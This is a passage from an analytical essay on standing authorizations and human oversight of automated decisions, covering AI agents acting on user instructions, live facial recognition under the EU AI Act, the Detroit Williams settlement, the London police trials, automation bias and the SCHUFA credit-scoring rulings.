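The signature proves what the buyer agreed to, but not that the agent interpreted it well. Suppose the instruction is "two good seats for under $300". Software can check the price, but someone has to judge what "good" means, and the agent might buy seats behind a pillar. The buyer could name acceptable sections of the hall, but might then miss a seat elsewhere they would have liked. A limit on the price of each item also doesn't limit how many items the agent buys. An instruction to buy any interesting book under $20 could become expensive unless it includes a monthly spending limit.

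### General warrants and other objections

A broad approval can leave every important decision to whoever carries it out. In eighteenth-century Britain, a general warrant let officials hunt for the authors and printers of a hostile publication even though the warrant did not name them. In the American colonies, customs officers used writs of assistance to search any place where they suspected smuggled goods. A writ lasted until six months after the monarch's death. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, written in response to such abuses, requires every warrant to specify the place to be searched and the people or things to be seized.

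An open-ended authorization to use live cameras against "serious crime in the city center" would have much the same faults, because police would choose whom to look for, where, and for how long. An authorization that names 30 people, two entrances and five days removes most of that discretion, but it still cannot name the thousands of people whose faces the cameras will scan.

The Fourth Amendment restricts governments, so a user may give an agent as much power over their own affairs as they wish. But an inbox also contains information that other people shared in confidence. The colleague who sent the group leader an unpublished manuscript, for example, never agreed to let an agent decide who should read it.

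People who approve a rule also cannot foresee every case it will cover. Baum and colleagues accept this and rely on revising the rule and escalating unfamiliar cases. Revision helps the next student, but the one the agent turned away has already lost a meeting. Escalation works only if the agent recognizes that a case is unfamiliar. A standing authorization is therefore safest for actions whose mistakes come to light quickly and are easy to reverse. For example, the group leader can offer the student another time, but she cannot undo the disclosure of a manuscript to a stranger.

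The approval may also create only an illusion of control, because a written agenda, a full log and regular renewals look like oversight even if nobody reads them. The NSA's phone-records program had a written standard, regular reports and repeated court renewals, but its software broke the standard every day for more than two years. Baum and colleagues say their framework makes such empty oversight easier to spot but cannot prevent it.

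One way to spot approval without real scrutiny is to check what the reviews have changed. The annual EU reports on live identification will show how many requests judges refused. A low number could mean that judges approve everything, or that police bring only strong cases. Stronger evidence would be the lack of any known case in which a judge narrowed a permit at renewal or police removed a camera because it achieved too little.

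### The case for authorizing a whole program

Some legal scholars answer the comparison with general warrants by arguing that mass searches need a different kind of control. Christopher Slobogin, in *Panvasive Surveillance, Political Process Theory, and the Nondelegation Doctrine* (2014), discusses surveillance of large numbers of people whom police have no reason to suspect. A judge cannot weigh the evidence against each of them, because there is none. Slobogin would instead require a legislature to authorize the program and set its limits, police to apply it evenly to everyone it covers, and courts to check that both have done so.

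The argument relies on politics to provide some of the protection that individual suspicion normally would. If a camera scans everyone, legislators and their voters have a reason to object when the scanning goes too far. Barry Friedman and Maria Ponomarenko similarly argue in *Democratic Policing* (2015) that police should act under rules the public has had a chance to debate beforehand. In *The Fourth Amendment as Administrative Governance* (2016), Daphna Renan points out that courts usually examine one search at a time and so miss what a program does as a whole. She wants continuing oversight of the program itself. The group leader also misses the overall pattern, on a smaller scale, when she reads refusals one by one.

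US courts have sometimes accepted general rules as the basis for searches, instead of requiring specific grounds for each one. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court required housing inspectors to get a warrant if a resident refused them entry. But a judge could grant the warrant based on reasonable standards for the whole area, such as the age of the buildings or the time since the last inspection, without evidence about that home.

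Two later cases show that a program's purpose can matter more than its results. In *Michigan Department of State Police v. Sitz* (1990), the Court upheld a checkpoint where police briefly stopped every driver to check for drunk driving. They stopped 126 vehicles and arrested two drunk drivers, about 1.6% of those stopped. In *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), the Court struck down checkpoints meant to find drugs, although about 9% of stops had led to an arrest. It objected that their main purpose was ordinary crime control, whereas the Michigan checkpoint dealt with an immediate danger on the road.

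A camera used to find wanted suspects resembles the Indianapolis checkpoints in purpose, though it leads to a stop only if it finds a match. These cases therefore support approving some searches by rule, but they do not clearly support approving the camera's searches that way.

The scholars' conditions are also harder to meet than they sound. A camera can scan everyone who passes and still be unfair if police put it only in neighborhoods whose residents have little political influence. Courts would have to examine where the cameras are, which the public in Prague can't do because the locations are secret. Legislation also needs accurate reporting to be effective. New Orleans had an ordinance and required quarterly reports, but the reports left out the arrests that followed live alerts.

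### A sample standing authorization

The sample below is for live cameras at a railway station. It assumes that national law allows the deployment, that a judge grants the authorization, and that a named officer is responsible for keeping to it. The numbers are illustrative.

| Term | Text |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To find the 30 people on the attached list, each wanted on an arrest warrant for murder, rape or armed robbery. Police may not use the cameras or their results for anything else. |
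| Scope | One camera at each of the station's two main entrances, from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m. Only the judge may add a name. The software deletes the facial data of anyone who does not match immediately. |
| Volume cap | The cameras switch off after 20 alerts in total. |
| Expiry | The authorization ends at 10 p.m. on the fifth day, whether or not police have found anyone. |
| Stop condition | Police switch the cameras off at once if officers detain someone who is not on the list, if anyone changes the software or its settings, or if nobody on the list is still wanted. |
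| Renewal test | There is no automatic renewal. Police must report how many faces the cameras scanned and how many alerts, false matches, stops and arrests followed. A different judge then decides whether the cameras found people whom police could not have found by less intrusive means. |

The cap also tests whether the system is as accurate as police claimed. Suppose 20,000 people pass the cameras each day. If the software wrongly flags one person in 10,000, it will produce about ten false alerts in five days, which leaves room for ten correct ones. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, it will produce about 20 on the first day, and the cameras will probably switch off that evening without anyone having to notice the problem or decide to act on it.

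With a cap, the cameras might switch off an hour before a murderer walks in. The judge has to accept that risk when setting the cap, and could reasonably set it much higher in a search for an abducted child.

Expiry also protects against people forgetting about a system that causes no obvious trouble. Hospitals have to review their standing medical orders regularly, but someone must remember to do it. Under the sample, police lose the cameras if they do nothing, so they have a reason to gather the figures and apply again.

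The group leader could write the same six terms for her agent. She might let it decline up to ten invitations a week, at most two of them from students, and forbid it to forward unpublished work. The authorization could end with the semester, or earlier if a student complains. Software can apply a cap on refusals more easily than a commitment to mentoring, but the cap only limits refusals, so the agent could still accept every student's invitation and give each student five minutes.

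## Should the check come when someone is affected, or afterwards?

A judge who approves a deployment in advance must decide before anyone knows whom the cameras will flag. Another approach lets a system scan and send alerts freely, and requires a human decision only at the point of effect, when an output leads someone to do something to a person or their property. That might be a stop, an arrest, a refused loan or a payment. Such actions are much rarer than scans, so someone could give each one proper attention. Rule-makers can also leave the check until afterwards and rely on records, audits and compensation.

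Long before the AI Act, EU law required a check at the point when someone is affected. In *Commission v Spain* (2006), the EU's Court of Justice held that Spain should have checked whether two Algerian men married to Spanish citizens were genuine and serious threats before turning them away. Spain had refused them because German authorities had entered alerts about them in the Schengen Information System, a shared border database. Biltgen (2024), a judge at the court, noted in a speech that neither alert gave a reason. An official can hardly assess a threat without knowing the reason for the alert, so a check at the border also depends on getting that information from the country that entered it.

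### Two people for each face match

Article 14(5) of the AI Act applies the same idea to remote biometric identification. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Like Article 26(10), the rule does not apply yet.

How much a second checker helps depends on how independently the two work. Suppose each wrongly confirms 40% of false matches. Both will confirm only 16% if they judge independently, but still 40% if the second always agrees with the first. Independent checking also rejects more correct matches, because two people who each confirm 95% of them will both confirm only about 90%.

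artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, part of the Act's explanatory text, is relaxed about how the two should work. One of them may be the person operating the system, and an automatic log of their checks may be enough of a record. Such a log can show that two people confirmed a match, but may not show whether the second already knew the first one's answer.

National or EU lawmakers can also exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities from the requirement where they consider two checkers disproportionate. There are reasons for this, since an officer may have no colleague available and the person may be walking away. But these authorities can arrest people or turn them back at a border, so the exemption removes the second checker where a mistake may do the most harm. For live police use, the Commission's non-binding guidelines still call for two checkers.

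### The Detroit settlement

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, after software wrongly linked him to a shoplifting case. They held him for thirty hours. Open Casebook's *Settlement Agreement in Williams v. City of Detroit* describes this as the first publicly reported wrongful arrest caused by a false face match.

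Two people had checked the match before the arrest. One, who had seen the thief only on security footage, picked Williams's photograph from a line-up. The other, a magistrate, signed the arrest warrant. Williams's lawsuit alleged that the detective had misled the magistrate by leaving facts out of the warrant application, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*.

The line-up added little evidence because it depended on the match. A face search finds people who look like the culprit, so a witness shown one of them among several strangers will probably choose that person, guilty or not. ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* calls this a "rigged lineup" and says it led to every wrongful arrest in Detroit that involved the technology.

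A rule against arresting someone on a match alone does not solve this problem, because a match and a line-up are technically two pieces of evidence. Metro Times reports that Detroit police still made a wrongful arrest under such a rule. In 2023, they accused a woman who was eight months pregnant of carjacking after a false match and after a victim picked her photograph from a line-up.

The city settled with Williams in June 2024. It paid him $300,000, according to White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, and agreed to a police directive with much more specific conditions. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) includes the directive, which works as follows:

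1. Police may search only with a still image, and only when investigating a robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion.
2. Two examiners and a supervisor must sign off on any match before a detective receives it as a lead.
3. The detective needs further independent and reliable evidence before making an arrest or requesting a warrant. A match combined with a line-up is not enough, and police may not hold a line-up based only on a match.
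4. If prosecutors bring charges, they receive a report on the search, including any flaws in the image and any changes that police made to it.

The report must also state how many other photographs of the same person the database holds. This can help the defense, because if the software matched one photograph of a man but not seven others, the match looks weaker.

Detroit's third condition is more demanding than Article 14(5). Two people who compare the same pair of photographs may make the same mistake about a lookalike, whereas phone records or DNA can show that the lookalike was somewhere else. But finding such evidence takes time, and an officer who receives a live alert has very little. Detroit avoids the problem by banning live facial recognition. A city that allows it could let officers approach someone after an alert but require an identity check before an arrest, roughly as London's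 police did in their early trials.

### What London officers did with the alerts

For their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, Fussey and Murray (2019) watched officers make these decisions at six trials of live facial recognition in 2018 and 2019. When the software found a match, officers in a control room compared the two faces. If they thought the match was credible, they sent colleagues to stop the person and check their identity.

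The cameras produced 42 matches that the researchers could analyze. Officers judged 26 of them credible, lost four of those people in the crowd and stopped the other 22. Eight of the 22 matches were right and 14 were wrong. The officers' judgment did improve on the software's, since 36% of the people they stopped were correct matches, compared with a confirmed 19% of all matches. (Nobody checked the identity of the people whose matches officers rejected, so the second figure could be too low.)

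Officers became more selective with experience. At the first two trials they accepted all five usable matches, and all were wrong. From the third trial on, they rejected 16 of 37, and eight of their 17 stops were right. Watchlists and equipment changed too, so practice may not explain the whole improvement. The early briefings had also told officers both that an alert was never enough by itself and that the system was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded".

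A second check by officers on the street mostly led to more stops. At the last two trials, they could compare the faces themselves on phones that showed the matches. They never rejected a control-room decision to stop someone, but frequently overruled decisions to let someone go. When officers in the control room disagreed with each other, the policy was also to intervene. Fussey and Murray call this a "presumption to intervene". Under Article 14(5), by contrast, either checker can prevent action by refusing to confirm the match.

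Requiring both the control room and the officers on the street to agree on a match can let wanted people go. At the final trial, the control room rejected a match, but officers stopped the person anyway and made an arrest because the match was correct. Had both groups needed to agree, the person would have walked away.

One of the eight correct matches led police to someone they no longer wanted, because the watchlist was out of date. Two people could not have discovered this mistake by comparing the photographs. A check made when someone is affected therefore has to cover the reason for the stop as well as the face.

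*MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019) reports that the Metropolitan Police attacked the findings when they appeared. As a measure of accuracy, the findings are now mainly of historical interest. The force's annual report for the year to September 2025 counts 10 false alerts among 2,077, from more than three million faces. Even if the force had missed nine out of ten false alerts, about 95% of its alerts would still have been right. Better software and settings have probably prevented more wrongful stops than the officers' review has.

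More accurate alerts may make the human check less careful. An officer who sees only one false alert in about 200 has little reason to expect the next alert to be wrong and little practice in recognizing false ones.

### Automation bias and Ben Green's objection

Recent experiments suggest that training does not remove automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and advice from a language model. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI. Those who received sound advice scored 85% on average, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 73%.

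The way a check works also affects how many errors people catch. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people review an AI system's suggestions. Participants who had to correct any error they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag it. A police force that makes officers fill in a form to reject an alert, but not to act on one, could create the same problem. People who were skeptical of AI caught errors more reliably, so the choice of reviewers may matter too. Neither experiment involved police or real people who would be harmed by a mistake, but the results fit the 2026 tests of approval prompts, in which many people let planted errors through.

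Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks such weaknesses undermine a whole approach to regulation. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies and found that they rested on an "uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He argues that the evidence suggests people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools. Officials can answer any objection by pointing to the person who makes the final decision, and that person may then take the blame for a mistake that began with the software or the choice to buy it.

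Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would review that case before an agency could adopt the tool. This would move the main decision to the start, as supporters of program-wide authorization also want, but agencies would have to test the later human check first.

People do sometimes catch errors. Green himself cites *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), in which Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied child-welfare hotline staff in a Pennsylvania county. Some of the risk scores the staff saw were miscalculated because of a technical fault, and they were less likely to follow those scores than correct ones. They also had information about the call and the family that could contradict a score, while an officer with only two photographs to compare has no such information.

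An imperfect check can also be better than none. London's officers rejected 16 matches that could otherwise have led to stops. Under Green's argument, police could keep that review but shouldn't use it to excuse software that is usually wrong. His objection is weaker when the software is accurate, as London's now seems to be, and stronger when reviewers are rushed. He said they are often "on a tight schedule" (Hindi, 2025, in *Green*).

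### Where SCHUFA's decisions were made

A human step at the end may also come too late to count as the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells banks and other companies scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it described its methods in broad terms but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, calling them trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

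This mattered because Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA argued that the bank made the decision, and a person might be involved there.

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. The judges held that when a score plays such a determining role, calculating it is already the decision. Otherwise, splitting the work between the agency and the bank could leave a gap in the law. The agency would owe no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could give none because it generally did not know how the agency had calculated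 the score.

The ruling does not ban credit scores. An automated decision of this kind is lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. The court left it to the German judges to decide whether German law provided a valid exception. It also did not say how heavily a bank must rely on a score before the score counts as the decision, so a bank that really weighs other evidence may fall outside the ruling.

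Regulators soon applied the reasoning more widely. On the day of the judgment, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information called it groundbreaking for AI-based decisions generally (*Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications*, 2023). In September 2025, Austria's data protection authority ruled against automated scoring by the credit agency KSV1870, according to PPC Land's *German court permits telecoms to share customer data with SCHUFA*. The German government plans to add a section on scoring to its data protection act (Heuking, 2026).

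The judgment does not bind British police, but its reasoning raises a question about the UK government's claim that facial recognition is not automated decision-making because a person always decides. At the first two London trials that Fussey and Murray observed, officers accepted every usable match, so the software in effect chose whom they stopped. The government's claim became more accurate once officers began rejecting matches. One sign of a real human check, then, is that reviewers sometimes reject the output.

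### Logs, samples, notice and remedies

If nobody can reliably check every case beforehand, an organization can examine cases later, but it needs a log to do so. A good log records each alert, who saw it and what they did, so investigators can find out whether an arrest began with a match, though not how carefully the reviewer looked.

Detroit's settlement required police to audit every arrest and arrest warrant that followed a face-search lead between February 2017 and August 2023, looking for independent evidence in each case. If they found none, they had to tell the prosecutor. Such an audit could help someone who still faces charges or was wrongfully convicted, but it comes too late to prevent the arrest.

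Auditors often examine a sample because they can't study every case, but a sample can miss rare faults, as with Utah's prescription reviews. If auditors drew 200 of London's 2,077 alerts at random, they would miss all ten false ones about 36% of the time. An audit of other people's cases also doesn't help the person affected by a false alert.

People can seek a remedy themselves only if they know what happened. The Detroit settlement requires police and prosecutors to tell defense lawyers when they used facial recognition as evidence, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). Without that notice, a lawyer may never think to question the match, as may have happened in New Orleans.

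Green points out that notice still leaves the person who was harmed with most of the work. A German Federal Court of Justice decision of October 21, 2026 shows how hard that can be. Four people wanted SCHUFA to explain their scores in more detail. The court set aside the earlier judgments in all four cases, and a court in Dresden must now rehear them (n-tv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026)). According to Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, a person's right to further details depends on whether a company based its decision mainly on the score. Consumers usually can't see how a company decided, but Hesse (2026), in *SCHUFA vor Gericht*, reports that the court made this easier for them to prove. In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only once it hurts"), Hubrig (2026) considers the rulings a dangerous precedent.

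Remedies work best for harms that can be reversed, as when a bank reconsiders a loan or a credit agency corrects a score. The Administrative Court of Wiesbaden found that SCHUFA had failed to explain a score of 85.96% to a consumer who then lost a loan. It required the data protection authority to enforce proper disclosure (PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*). In Bremen, a man whose score had kept him from renting a home or getting insurance won 1,000 euros (IamExpat's *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules*). The money may compensate him for some of the trouble, but it doesn't get him the home he might have rented.

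An arrest is harder to repair. Williams received his settlement more than four years after police handcuffed him in front of his daughters, and the money can't undo what they saw. The lawsuit did more for other people, because it led to Detroit's new rules and gave a federal court the power to enforce them for four years.

Reviewing decisions afterwards does least to address the effects of being watched. At one London camera trial, two people walked past the information boards and then ran down a side street. Police stopped and searched them and arrested them for drug offenses, though the cameras had not matched either of them. Another man covered his face and was fined £90 after a confrontation with officers. A rule about checking matches would not have applied to any of these encounters.

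Other people may change their behavior without meeting an officer. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped after news reports in June 2013 about NSA surveillance. Other events could have contributed, but the timing suggests that some readers avoided lawful articles because they thought someone might be watching. These readers had no decision to appeal and no way to show an auditor which articles they had avoided.

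| Where the harm arises | Example | What a check at the point of effect can do | What later review can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Someone avoids a street or a protest because of the cameras | Very little, because no match or decision about that person follows | Lead officials to shrink or end the program |
| Alert | An officer learns where someone is, or a lender sees a wrong score | Limit how the recipient acts on it | Correct the list or score and delete the record |
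| Action | A wrongful arrest or a refused loan | Prevent it, if the checker has independent evidence and enough time | Reverse the refusal, drop the charges or pay compensation, but not undo the arrest |
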